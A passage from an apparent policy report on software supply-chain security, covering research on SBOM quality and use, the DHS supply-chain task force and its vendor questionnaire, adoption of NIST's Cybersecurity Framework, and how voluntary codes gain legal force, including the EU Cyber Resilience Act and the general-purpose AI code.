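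The true share of popular projects may be slightly lower, since the search engine led the team straight to projects with SBOM files. It could also be higher, because the team discarded files whose names contained words such as "test" or "package", and some of those files may have been genuine lists. The bigger limitation is that commercial suppliers often send SBOMs privately to customers, so a search of public code provides little information about those suppliers.

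The 152 projects had 620 SBOM files, 336 in SPDX and 284 in CycloneDX. Both formats are in use, which is consistent with the participants' decision not to choose between them. Half the files came from projects written in one programming language, Go. None used the newest version of SPDX. The files averaged 7.1 on a ten-point scale that measures completeness and correct use of the format and includes NTIA's seven fields. The score mostly reflects whether the fields are filled in, so a file with wrong information can still score well.

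Novikov and colleagues also mention that another team found 78,612 different SBOMs in an archive of public code. That is a small number for an archive that holds hundreds of millions of projects.

Commercial practice is harder to observe. *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (2025), a study of security work at software organisations, ranks producing and delivering SBOMs among the eleven least adopted tasks it covers, even though US policy was making it compulsory for some suppliers. Earlier surveys also found low adoption, but they were small. The best known, from the first years after the executive order, combined 17 interviews with survey responses from 65 people in 15 countries. Respondents saw transparency as the main benefit of SBOMs. *Augmenting Software Bills of Materials with Software Vulnerability Description* (2025) reviews several such studies,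 including one with ten Italian practitioners, and links low adoption partly to a lack of knowledge about SBOMs.

### Lists that meet the minimum

Bhuiyan and colleagues checked 10,000 SBOMs against the seven fields in NTIA's 2021 minimum, and none met it. They requested the SBOMs from GitHub for the 1,000 most popular active projects in each of ten programming languages, skipping projects that had switched off GitHub's SBOM feature.

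All of the lists failed because none named the supplier of the main program or of any component. Every list did give component names, unique identifiers, relationships, an author and a timestamp. The share of lists with version numbers varied by programming language. In Swift, which developers use mainly for iPhone apps, 98.8% of the lists had a version for every top-level component, but in Python, the main language of AI development, only 29.9% did.

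GitHub's tool reads the files in which developers declare the packages they need. These files normally give a package's name and often its version, but not its supplier. The tool only copied what was in the files, so it left out anything that someone would have had to look up. *Mind the Gap* (2026) ran three other widely used tools, Syft, Trivy and cdxgen, on JavaScript and Rust projects and found the supplier field just as empty in the resulting SBOMs.

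The participants were working on this same naming problem in April 2019. CISA's new "component producer" field makes the question clearer, but the agencies admit that some ambiguity will remain until people agree on how to identify the makers of software. They also tell authors to mark a component's provenance as unknown if its producer isn't clear. An honest "unknown" is more useful than a blank, but a tool could also move much closer to compliance by printing "unknown" on every line.

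### Lists that are accurate

A complete list can still be wrong. To test this, Bhuiyan and colleagues took 200 projects in each of three languages and used the languages' own installation tools or records to find which packages each project needed. They then compared those packages with the lists from four SBOM tools. In each cell below, the first figure is the average share of real components that the tool listed, and the second is the average share of listed components that were real.

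| Tool | Python | Java | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 57.3% / 33.7% | 38.2% / 46.8% | 86.7% / 88.2% |
| Microsoft SBOM Tool | 66.4% / 44.4% | 98.4% / 79.3% | 80.3% / 87.9% |
| Trivy | 32.3% / 20.3% | 54.9% / 55.7% | 26.5% / 65.1% |
| Syft | 34.1% / 13.2% | 36.9% / 55.7% | 40.0% / 63.8% |

The results vary widely. Microsoft's tool found almost every component in Java projects, so a hospital with such a list could be fairly confident about whether its software contained Log4j. But Trivy missed about three in four components in JavaScript projects.

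No tool did well on Python. The best missed a third of the packages, and more than half of what it listed wasn't in the reference list. Version data was also poor. GitHub's tool gave a version for about 80% of the Python components it listed, but the version was right for only 21.6% of the components it had correctly identified in the sample. Measuring quality by counting filled-in fields would not have revealed these errors.

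These figures may understate how well some tools perform. The team ran all the tools on source code, but a supplier can make a list while building the finished program, when more information is available. The team also counted a range of versions as an error. The JavaScript sample, however, was easier in one way, because it included only projects with a lockfile, a record of the exact version of every package installed. *Mind the Gap* found that without a lockfile, the tools disagreed even more or produced an empty SBOM.

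The results also depend on the choice of reference list. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) found that another tool that uses GitHub's data got the version right 66.6% of the time in a sample of Python projects, three times the figure from Bhuiyan and colleagues. The studies used different projects and methods, so neither percentage is a fixed measure of the software's accuracy. But the earlier study also found only moderate accuracy in identifying packages and poor accuracy for suppliers and licences.

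Some of the mistakes have simple causes. Python developers often list the packages they need in a text file. According to *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025), Trivy and Syft picked up only the packages written with an exact version. They would include "requests==2.31.0" in the SBOM but leave out "requests", though both lines install the same library. Tools also search whole folders and may list packages that developers use to test or release the program but never ship to customers.

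Other mistakes come from the standards. *Mind the Gap* concludes that these don't define precisely which components to include, how to record where they came from or how to describe the connections between them. Each tool's developers therefore decide for themselves. The 2026 revision settles the first point by calling for every component at every layer, but it still leaves much to developers.

Errors in a list carry over into the search for flaws. Version 77.0.3 of setuptools, a popular Python package, has two known flaws. When Bhuiyan and colleagues searched a database for the package without giving a version, they got six flaws, and a buyer would have to work out which applied. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites an older comparison in which nine tools examined the same application and found from 17 to 332 components with known flaws. TechInformed describes another early test, from 2023,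 in which six tools run on 26 Java projects also produced different lists for the same project.

A buyer who receives a perfect SBOM still needs a scanner to compare it with a database of flaws, and scanners' results differ too. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a research review, describes a large test of two popular scanners, Trivy and Grype. The number of flaws they found in the same SBOMs differed widely, even though they use similar databases.

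This evidence makes one claim in the 2026 revision look optimistic. The agencies say they dropped the old allowance for honest mistakes because, with better tools, "recipients can expect SBOM data to be accurate". Bhuiyan and colleagues published their results in the same month as the revision. Accuracy has probably improved since 2021, but a buyer who took the agencies' statement literally could easily miss a flaw. The risk is greatest when a supplier uses a weak tool, because the buyer usually has no easy way to tell that an entry is missing.

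### Lists that buyers act on

Evidence that buyers use the lists is the scarcest of all. *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* reports from interviews that organisations were not yet consuming SBOMs, and that some still treated producing them as a compliance "checkbox" that no one strictly enforced. The older survey of 65 respondents also found a lack of use and a need for better tools to read the lists.

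OpenSSF's 2025 guide indirectly supports this. The guide, which SBOM enthusiasts wrote seven years after NTIA's first meeting, says that the usefulness of SBOMs beyond keeping an inventory "is not well understood". It gives thirteen answers to the question "Once I generate or receive an SBOM, what do I do with it?", such as checking a product before buying it, responding to an incident, finding components whose makers no longer support them, and examining a company before a takeover. But all thirteen assume that the SBOM is accurate and complete, and the guide acknowledges that some uses are still only possibilities.

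Critics conclude that suppliers produce SBOMs to satisfy a contract or a regulator, and that customers file them unread. If so, the lists cost money and protect no one. A buyer who demands an SBOM but never opens it rewards a bad list as much as a good one, so the supplier will run the cheapest tool and send whatever it produces. Requiring lists that no one reads could also do harm over time, because executives may believe they have dealt with a risk that no one in the company is watching.

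Supporters reply that the work had to happen in this order. Lists had to exist before anyone could use them, and buyers would have been foolish to rely on the tools of 2021. NTIA's participants, whose motto was "crawl, then walk, then run", first agreed on what a list was, and tools followed. The 2021 minimum covered only the top layer of components because the tools of the time could handle little more. CISA could ask for every layer in 2026 because the tools had improved. On this view, low use in the early years is weak evidence about how useful SBOMs will eventually be.

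The supporters are right about the early years, when it was sensible for a hospital to ignore a list with two-thirds of the components missing. But their argument is weaker about what happens next, because accuracy doesn't improve by itself. Suppliers correct errors when someone complains, and buyers won't complain about lists they don't read. Buyers and toolmakers each have some reason to wait for the other, much like the firms that would adopt a common format only if others did.

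A few large buyers could break this deadlock without a new law by running their own scans on a sample of the products they buy, comparing the results with the suppliers' SBOMs and asking about the differences. This would take far less work than checking everything, and suppliers wouldn't know which products a buyer would check. The 2026 revision permits such checks but doesn't recommend a method or a threshold, so each buyer would have to invent its own.

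### Fewer or shorter compromises?

The studies described here measured how many SBOMs exist, what they contain, and how well tools find known flaws. None measured whether organisations with SBOMs suffer fewer compromises or recover from them sooner.

When NTIA closed the talks, it wrote that enterprises with SBOMs had "quickly determined" whether their software contained Log4j. In the 2026 revision, CISA and its partners write that SBOMs significantly improve response times. NTIA gave no figures, and the 2026 revision cites no study for its claim. Both claims are still plausible, since searching a database is faster than writing to many suppliers.

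The Log4j flaw would have made a good test of whether component lists help. Thousands of organisations faced the same problem in the same week, some with lists and some without, and researchers could have compared how long each took to find and fix its copies. They would have had to allow for the fact that companies with lists in 2021 were probably unusually careful and would have responded faster anyway. Comparing products within one company would have reduced this difficulty, because the same security team would have handled products with and without lists.

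Even a good result would mainly show faster responses, because SBOMs are more likely to shorten compromises than to prevent the initial ones. An SBOM can help an organisation respond once someone has announced a flaw in a component, but it does little to stop an attacker who has slipped malicious code into a component that everyone still trusts. Comparing hashes before installation can reveal that someone has replaced the real file. But the SolarWinds attackers added their code while the company was building its update, so the official file was itself malicious and its hash would have matched.

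## What have a standing task force and a national framework produced?

Both Senate bills tell CISA to build on the Information and Communications Technology Supply Chain Risk Management Task Force, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in December 2018 with the IT and communications industries. NTIA ended each of its talks once the participants had published something, but the task force's charters covered about seven years, and it took up new subjects during that time. It wrote mainly for organisations that buy technology. NIST's much better-known Cybersecurity Framework, first published in 2014, is a general guide to managing security risks. Federal auditors have spent years trying to find out who uses it.

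### A task force that wrote for buyers

The task force began with 60 members, including Accenture, AT&T, Cisco, Comcast and Dell. According to CISA, it intended to be one of industry's main contacts with the Federal Acquisition Security Council, which Congress had just created to help keep risky suppliers out of federal purchasing. CISA's later list, *ICT SCRM Task Force Members*, includes the CIA, the FBI, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the research organisation RAND. CISA's *DHS ICT SCRM Task Force Year Two Report 2020* (2020) names three co-chairs, two of them from industry.

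Early on, task force members collected nearly 200 supplier threats and sorted them into nine categories, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA Task Force Makes Progress in Supply Chain Security*. They also wrote a report of scenarios showing how such threats might unfold, which had reached its third version by 2021. The task force made three recommendations to lawmakers, the first of which was to keep using the task force.

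Another working group looked at lists of qualified bidders and manufacturers, which buyers use to consider only suppliers they have already vetted. It advised on how to build and use such lists but didn't name approved companies. In 2023 the task force published two guides for small and medium-sized businesses and a framework for hardware bills of materials, which list a product's chips and circuit boards as an SBOM lists its software components. The framework suggests common names for the parts and a common layout for the list.

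Nearly all of this is information or a shared format, which companies can accept without changing how they make anything. The main exception was the recommendation to buy from original manufacturers. Defense Daily's *Task Force Approves Recommendations Of ICT Supply Chain Risk Management Working Groups* describes it as a call for a federal purchasing rule, so it would have put the new duty on government buyers.

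### Ninety questions for a supplier

The task force's most practical document is CISA's *Vendor Supply Chain Risk Management (SCRM) Template* (2021), a questionnaire that a buyer sends to a possible supplier. It has more than 90 main questions, many with follow-ups, on subjects including software design, background checks and volcanic eruptions. The supplier answers most of them with "yes", "no", "alternate" (meaning it deals with the risk in another way) or "not applicable", then attaches supporting documents and signs the form.

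A hospital choosing between two scheduling programs, for example, could use some of the answers like this:

| Question to the supplier | What the hospital could do with the answer |
|---|---|
| Do you provide a bill of materials covering all programmable hardware, firmware and software? | Get the list before signing, and search it when someone announces a flaw |
| Do you buy hardware parts only from original manufacturers or licensed resellers? | If not, ask how the supplier detects counterfeits |
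| Must your suppliers tell you when they change subcontractors? | Write a similar duty into the hospital's own contract |
| Can customers verify that a software release or patch is genuine? | Have IT staff run the check before installing anything |
| How do you notify customers of an incident that affects the product? | Compare the answer with the hospital's own reporting deadlines |

The template leaves the hospital to decide which answers should rule a supplier out. CISA calls it "non-prescriptive" and suggests using it to compare new suppliers, asking follow-up questions where necessary. A "no" can therefore be useful if it leads to a conversation or a contract clause. But the answers come from a company that wants the sale, and a small hospital has few ways to check them.

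Some suppliers can skip most of the questions. A supplier with a current security certificate, such as ISO 27001, can leave out the rest of the information-security section, and one that can prove its controls fully match NIST's supply-chain guidance can go straight to the signature page. These shortcuts are sensible, because a supplier with 500 customers shouldn't have to write 500 sets of answers. A supplier that has already given the buyer supply-chain information can also send just an update on what has changed. This shortcut is harder to defend, because the earlier answers may have been poor.

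Ninety questions are also a lot for a small firm. The task force later wrote a version for small businesses with three worked examples, the first about access controls, and marked which questions concern the buyer, the supplier or the company that assembles the system. A convener would have to add questions for AI, because the template covers how a supplier traces the components in its product but not where a dataset came from or who labelled it.

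### Signs of use, and signs of life

There is some evidence that people use the template. The *Vendor Supply Chain Risk Management Questionnaire* from the City of Greeley, Colorado, has the same section headings in the same order, so city staff almost certainly adapted it from the template. *Towards a New Supply Chain Cybersecurity Risk Analysis Technique* (2024), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, reprints the template as an annex. These two examples are very little evidence, but private buyers could be using the template widely without outsiders knowing, since companies rarely publish the questions they send to suppliers. The task force could have learned more by asking its 60 members, many of them large buyers, whether they had replaced their own questionnaires with the template.

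The number of users matters because a supplier can reuse one set of answers only if many buyers use the template. If few do, the template adds another form for suppliers to fill in.

It is unclear whether the task force still exists. Its charter ran out in January 2026, and by the start of December there was no public sign that CISA had renewed it. One of its last known projects was a working group on AI supply-chain risks. The task force had recently formed that group when CISA last renewed the charter, in February 2024, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Approves 2-year Extension of ICT Supply Chain Task Force*. If the group left notes or drafts, they would be the most useful thing for a new AI process to inherit.

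CISA's role in AI policy has also become less certain. Geller (2026) reported in November, in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the White House had left the agency out of a new AI task force. Experts told him the omission could hamper the task force's work with companies that run critical infrastructure. The 2026 bill would still put CISA in charge of the supply-chain process.

### The framework NIST wrote in a year

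A presidential order of 12 February 2013 told NIST to lead the development of the Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary, consensus-based guide for the companies that run critical infrastructure, such as banks, power stations and pipelines. NIST asked for written suggestions, held five workshops around the country between April and November, and published a draft for comment in October. It issued the first version on 12 February 2014. Congress wrote NIST's role into law that December.

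The framework has three parts. The core lists the results an organisation should aim for. Version 1.1, from 2018, had 108 of them under five headings: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Four tiers describe how methodical an organisation is, from "partial" to "adaptive". A profile records which results the organisation achieves now or wants to achieve.

A small water utility might start with a result in the core that reads "Remote access is managed". In its current profile, it records that all its operators log in from home with one shared password. In its target profile, it writes that each operator should have a separate account and confirm every login on a phone. The utility can then budget for the changes needed to get from one to the other. The framework refers to more detailed standards for controlling remote access, but it doesn't require phone confirmation or any other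 particular measure. If the utility decided that a longer shared password was enough, its managers could still say that they used the framework.

The 2014 version of the framework had no separate category for supply chains. Version 1.1 added one with five outcomes, and version 2.0, published in February 2024, has ten. Version 2.0 also moved the category to a new sixth heading, "govern", which covers the decisions that senior managers should make. Under version 2.0, an organisation should know its suppliers, rank them by how much it depends on them, investigate them before signing, and put security requirements in their contracts. It should also monitor them during the contract, include important ones in its incident plans, and decide in advance what happens when the relationship ends.

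An organisation can use the task force's questionnaire to carry out the investigation before signing, but as with remote access, it decides for itself how much investigation is enough.

### Sixteen sectors, and few answers

When Congress put NIST's role into law, it also told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its audit agency, to review the framework regularly. Federal policy divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, each with at least one lead government agency and a coordinating council for its companies. GAO wanted to know how many organisations in each sector used the framework, and how.

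GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018), the first of these reviews to focus on adoption, found that nobody knew how widely the framework was used. Twelve sectors had guidance on using it, but none of the 16 councils could measure its use, because they generally didn't collect such information from companies. No lead agency had measured it either, and GAO told all nine to develop a method. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020) found that two had done so and two more had started.

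According to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), lead agencies could give an answer for three of the 16 sectors by November 2021. Those three answers are weaker than they sound. The agencies had taken first steps in four other sectors and none in the remaining nine.

In the defence industry, the Pentagon found that about 95% of its contracts, excluding those for off-the-shelf products, contained a clause requiring NIST security controls that it had matched to the framework. This doesn't show that contractors complied with the clause, and in 2019 the department's inspector general had found that the department didn't consistently track whether they did. In the government facilities sector, a 2017 presidential order required federal agencies to use the framework and report on their risks. In May 2018 officials rated 71 of 96 agencies "at risk" or "high risk", partly because they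 hadn't adopted parts of the framework.

The first two figures come from organisations that had little choice about using the framework, and only the third, for water utilities, measures voluntary use. The EPA offered free security assessments and reported that 146 of 264 eligible utilities had adopted the framework. But 146 is also the number that completed the first assessment and two follow-ups, so the EPA seems to have counted finishing the assessments as adoption. The 146 utilities are well under 1% of the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States.

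Other agencies ran surveys, with these results:

| Who took part | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Energy: a poll sent to 145 security experts at 77 companies | 71% said they used the framework, most of them alongside the Energy Department's own model | Covers experts, sometimes several from one company |
| IT and related sectors: 100 small and medium-sized firms, late 2019 | 63 used the framework, alone or with others | Each sector has thousands of firms, and none had more than 40 in the survey |
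| Hospitals: a survey by an outside organisation, published in 2023 | Hospitals had adopted 70.7% of the framework | Covers only hospitals that responded |
| Food and agriculture: a request to about 350 representatives | Too few replies to use | No private company answered the questions on adoption |

Of the first three figures, those for energy and IT give the share of respondents who used the framework at all, while the hospital figure measures how much of it hospitals had put in place. All three probably overstate use in the wider sector, because an organization that has never heard of the framework is unlikely to answer a survey about it.

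### Why the rest couldn't say

The framework was voluntary, and companies did not have to report whether they used it. Eight of the nine lead agencies told GAO that this made it hard to find out what the framework had achieved. Staff at the Department of Health and Human Services added that companies had no incentive to report. Some agencies also had more urgent work. In 2021, for example, the department was dealing with the pandemic and a rise in ransomware attacks on hospitals.

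The Treasury, which leads on financial services, said it couldn't compel banks to answer. That power belongs mostly to the banking regulators, and the Treasury hadn't obtained the information through them. As of February 2025, the Treasury still had no date for finishing its measures.

The lack of legal power doesn't fully explain the gaps. The Department of Transportation had no more power over shipping or bus companies than the Agriculture Department had over food companies, yet it received 857 responses to its survey. It sent the survey through the leaders of the sector's own councils and asked only about the framework, while the Agriculture Department put its questions in a general request for the sector's annual report. A voluntary survey can work if the people asking are persistent and the form is short, though it will still miss the least attentive companies.

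Counting the recommendations GAO has closed would overstate how much the government knows about improvements. By March 2024 GAO considered that six of the nine agencies had carried out its 2018 recommendation to develop a method. It also closed a later recommendation to the Agriculture Department, on reporting improvements, as "implemented", although the department reported in January 2025 that the extent of any improvement was "unknown" because companies had little information and were unwilling to share it. The department had done what GAO asked by trying to find out.

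GAO's experience suggests that a new process shouldn't put off measurement, though both Senate bills would allow it to. When GAO first asked about adoption figures, the framework was a few years old, the agencies had no baseline, and companies weren't used to reporting. A convener could at least agree with participants on one short survey before they finish the document.

### Why it spread anyway

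Despite these gaps, the framework has clearly spread more widely than any of NTIA's privacy texts. According to NIST, people had downloaded it about 1.6 million times by October 2021. It has been translated into at least seven languages, including Arabic, Japanese and Portuguese, and many foreign governments have adopted it. Downloads don't measure use, since a student and a power company each count once, but 1.6 million of them do show demand for the document.

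The framework appeals mostly because its five headings give organisations a shared vocabulary. Before 2014, a company's security staff might follow one standard, its auditors another and its largest customer a third. With the headings, a board member without technical expertise could ask why the company scored well on "protect" and badly on "recover". An insurer could put similar questions to a hospital and a steelworks and compare the answers. The vocabulary became more useful as more organisations adopted it.

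Regulators also affected whether firms adopted the framework. The financial industry's coordinating council wrote a profile that matches the framework to the rules banks already have to follow, so that a bank can use one assessment for several purposes. The council kept asking regulators to recognise the profile. Treasury officials told GAO that financial firms concentrate on what regulators require, and that most would be unlikely to adopt the framework unless regulators required it. The officials thought the vocabulary was useful, but that regulators' approval would persuade firms to spend money on the framework.

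NIST also gave companies little to object to, because it let each organisation choose its own targets. A firm that already followed an international standard could find it among the framework's references and keep following it. Firms still made the expensive decisions themselves, such as how many people to hire or which old machines to replace. The law required this flexibility, and GAO concluded in 2015 that the framework met the requirement.

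The drawback is that a company can truthfully say it uses the framework even if its current profile is careless and its target modest, so the claim tells others little about its security. CISA partly addressed this in October 2022 by publishing a shorter set of performance goals, each matched to a practice in the framework. Such goals are easier to check than a profile that each organisation writes for itself.

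### Are its users more secure?

Critics of the framework can fairly object that none of this shows better security. A company could complete its profiles, brief its board and still lose its customers' data. The available evidence addresses only part of this objection.

The water utilities provide the most detailed figures. They reported carrying out 38% of the activities on the EPA's list at the first assessment and 50% after two follow-ups, which left half the list undone. The EPA correctly describes this as a 32% increase, but the rise of 12 percentage points is a clearer measure of progress. The utilities had also asked for help, received it free and stayed for all three rounds, and the EPA had no comparison group of utilities that went without help. The figures therefore show that willing utilities with an adviser make progress, but not how much of that progress is due to the adviser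 and how much to the framework.

The Pentagon later reported a similar result for defence companies. Those that went through its security review more than once improved by an average of 42% in the practices it covered. Companies that return for a second review are probably more motivated than the rest, and some need to satisfy the department to win contracts.

In energy, few companies credited the framework with improvements. Of 57 respondents, 12 said it had improved their basic security practices, 11 their risk management and seven their response to incidents. But all 12 organisations that GAO interviewed for its 2020 review used the framework and reported benefits. GAO had selected those 12, so the energy figures are probably closer to the truth, though a company can also improve because of the framework without realising it.

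A more direct measure of security comes from CISA, which scans the internet-facing systems of organisations that sign up, looking for flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Between April 2022 and June 2023, the average number of these flaws on participants' networks fell, and the Department of Homeland Security linked this to the performance goals. That is a real improvement, whatever caused it. But the scanning service tells organisations which flaws they have, and that alone would lead many of them to install the updates, so the fall is better evidence for free scanning than for the framework.

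None of these measures counts break-ins. Five of the nine lead agencies told GAO that they found it hard to trace any effect to the framework. Energy Department officials said that if a company installs a tool to meet one of the framework's results and the tool later stops an attack, no one can say whether the tool or the framework deserves the credit. Evaluators could still compare break-ins at companies that use the framework with break-ins at companies that don't, just as doctors can compare patients who had a treatment with patients who didn't without knowing which part of it worked.

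The harder problem is finding the data for such a comparison. King and Lenox could test the chemical industry's programme because the EPA published emissions for both members and non-members. No comparable public register records break-ins at American companies. A simple count could also make the better company look worse, because a company with good detection will find more of its break-ins than a careless one. Insurers are in the best position to try, because they ask customers about their security before selling a policy and later see who makes a claim and for how much.

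## How does a best practice differ from a binding standard?

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is voluntary for a water utility but mandatory for a federal agency, even though the text is the same. Several arrangements fall between advice and legal duty, such as a code with legal effect, which is a voluntary text that a law or regulator recognises as a way to comply.

| | Advice | Voluntary consensus standard | Procurement condition | Code with legal effect | Statutory duty |
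|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | An agency or the participants | Members of a standards body | The buyer, often by citing an existing text | Experts or companies, with an authority's approval | Legislators, who often leave the detail to others |
| Who must follow it | Nobody | Nobody | Suppliers that want the contract | Nobody, but everyone covered must obey the law behind it | Everyone the law covers |
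| How precise it is | Varies, and often vague on costly steps | Usually precise enough to test | As precise as the text it cites | More precise than the law behind it | Often broad, with some exact numbers and deadlines |
| Who checks | Usually nobody | A certifier, if the company hires one | The buyer or its auditor | The regulator | A regulator or a court |
| What breach costs | Nothing directly | The certificate, if there is one | The contract, and sometimes damages | An easier way to comply, plus a fine if the company also broke the law | Fines or loss of the market |
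| How fast it can change | Months, if someone has the job | Often years | With the next contract | Months or years | Years |

Statutes are often less precise than voluntary texts on the same subject. Legislators know that technical detail goes out of date quickly, so they write a broad duty and leave a regulator or standards body to specify the details. Buyers have the most freedom, since they can change their terms from one contract to the next and ask for more than the law requires.

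### How advice acquires legal force

Even pure advice can have legal consequences without any new rule. A company that claims to follow a code and doesn't may be deceiving its customers. In 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle FTC charges over its tracking of people who used Apple's Safari browser. One charge was that Google had falsely claimed to follow the code of the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry group whose members promise to disclose what data they collect. No law had required Google to follow that code. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, and it could seek a fine here only because Google was already under an order from an earlier privacy case. A company can also avoid the risk by not claiming to follow a code.

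Staying silent about a best practice gives an organization less protection in a negligence case. In *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five* (2002), a girl was hurt when she fell from climbing equipment at a South Carolina school. The trial judge kept the jury from seeing a federal agency's playground safety guidelines because they didn't bind the school district. The state's supreme court held that the jury should have seen them because the guidelines, though voluntary, were evidence of what a careful school would do.

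Following common practice helps a defendant, but the defendant can still be held liable. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs missed weather warnings because they had no working radio receivers, and they lost their barges in a storm. Most tug owners hadn't installed radios either. The court still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

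Some states give companies a legal defence if they follow named guidance. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives a business a defence against negligence and similar claims after a data breach if it had a written security programme that reasonably conformed to one of the recognised frameworks on a list that includes NIST's. The business has to prove that it conformed, which is hard when the framework lets each organisation choose its own targets. A Texas law on AI, in force since January 2026, offers a defence to some companies that find and fix their own violations and substantially follow NIST's guidance on the risks of generative AI.

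Contracts can also make advice binding. NIST has no power to punish anyone for ignoring the security controls it writes, but in October 2024 Pennsylvania State University agreed to pay $1.25 million to settle claims that it had neglected those controls, which 15 defence and space contracts required. It admitted no liability. A former chief information officer at one of its laboratories had brought the case under the False Claims Act, which lets insiders sue on the government's behalf, and he received $250,000.

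CISA's best practices for AI supply chains could be cited in court even if Congress never made them compulsory. Company lawyers who help draft them would know this and have a reason to prefer vague wording, because an exact recommendation is easier to cite against a company that ignored it. State laws that offer a defence to companies that followed such practices create the opposite incentive, because a company can prove that it followed a text only if the text is reasonably clear.

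### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), combines a statutory duty with voluntary standards. It covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to another device or a network, except products that have their own rules, such as cars and medical devices. Manufacturers must not sell products with known exploitable flaws. They must fix new flaws without delay, distribute security updates, have a policy for receiving reports from researchers, and draw up an SBOM in a common machine-readable format, covering "at the very least the top-level dependencies".

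Suppose Northside Software, the imaginary supplier of the hospital's scheduling program, releases a new version in Europe after 11 December 2027, when most of the act starts to apply. It must keep an SBOM in its technical file and show the file to the authorities on request, but it doesn't have to publish the SBOM or give it to the hospital. The SBOM must name ReportMaker, which Northside chose, but can leave out Log4j, which is inside ReportMaker. Northside could therefore obey the SBOM rule, and the hospital still couldn't look up whether it had the faulty library. The act partly compensates for this by making Northside responsible for dealing with the flaw.

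The act sets out what manufacturers must achieve but mostly not how. The Commission has asked Europe's three official standards bodies to supply the detail in what EU law calls harmonised standards. These are voluntary consensus standards, but a company that follows one gets a legal presumption of conformity. Help Net Security's *17 draft Cyber Resilience Act standards are open for comment* (2026) explains that a regulator then treats the product as lawful unless someone shows otherwise. A company may instead prove compliance in another way.

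The value of the presumption depends on the product. Northside can assess an ordinary scheduling program itself, with or without a standard. The maker of a password manager, which the act classes as an important product, must pay an outside assessor unless it fully applies the relevant standards or an approved equivalent. A firewall needs outside assessment or certification in any case. Applying the voluntary standards therefore saves the password manager's maker the cost of an outside assessment. That is a much stronger reason to adopt them than companies had to adopt any of NTIA's documents.

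The standards bodies must also hear from groups other than manufacturers. According to Help Net Security, the 17 product drafts released in August 2026 were open to comment from 41 member organisations and from four groups representing consumers, the environment, workers and small businesses.

A company that breaks the main requirements faces a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities can order a product off the market, and they can buy products under a false identity to inspect them. Giving them misleading information carries a separate fine. But most manufacturers will assess their own products, so a poor SBOM may go unnoticed until an inspector asks for it.

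Some duties under the EU Cyber Resilience Act took effect on 11 September 2026, when manufacturers had to start reporting severe incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced. They must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), and a final report on an exploited flaw within 14 days of having a fix. The Commission published more than 80 pages of guidance on the act in July. The guidance isn't binding, but Mondaq reports that regulators are likely to follow it, so companies will probably treat it as more than advice.

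### The code for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. To spell out these duties, the Commission's AI Office convened about a thousand participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere in September 2024. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text and published three drafts for comment before the final version appeared on 10 July 2025. This process differs from all three American designs because neither the convener nor the companies wrote the document.

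The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) calls the code a "voluntary tool" and confirms that providers can use it to show compliance with the AI Act. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" from these companies but says little about what that means.

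The code is more specific. Each company must state which attackers it means to keep out, including at least its own insiders and outsiders not backed by a government. It must then protect the model's weights against them throughout the model's life. The listed measures include keeping a register of every device that stores the weights, encrypting them, limiting who can access them and checking the backgrounds of those who can. Companies also agree to test their defences and look for signs of tampering in their training data. They may substitute other measures that achieve the same aims. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since an attacker would gain little by stealing it.

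It is hard to get companies to adopt costly controls, such as checking training data for tampering, through a best-practice document. The transparency chapter includes a form on which providers record, among other things, where their training data came from and how they selected it. The AI Office can ask to see the form, but the public can't.

The European Commission (2025) says it will focus on whether signatories follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, while other companies must demonstrate compliance with the AI Act by other means and can expect more questions. But following the code doesn't create the formal presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) describes the code as bridging the gap until such standards exist.

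Some 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI, signed the code at the start, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. A newsletter, *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), counted 29 signatories in February 2026, but the Commission's list in September had 21. All the large companies from the first announcement were still on it, along with Anthropic. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show compliance with the other duties in its own way. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

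The refusals matter less than they would for pure advice, because Meta must obey the AI Act whether or not it signs. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

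The act also allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if the participants didn't produce an adequate code by August 2025. This power is close to the penalty default that Kaminski found missing from NTIA's privacy talks. It may help explain why so many companies accepted the code, although the promise of easier compliance probably mattered too.

Signatories to the EU's general-purpose AI code have kept meeting since its publication, unlike the group that wrote NTIA's app code, which dispersed. The AI Office chairs the signatories' taskforce, which held its fourth meeting in July 2026 to discuss how to carry out particular measures, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

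### The case for advice

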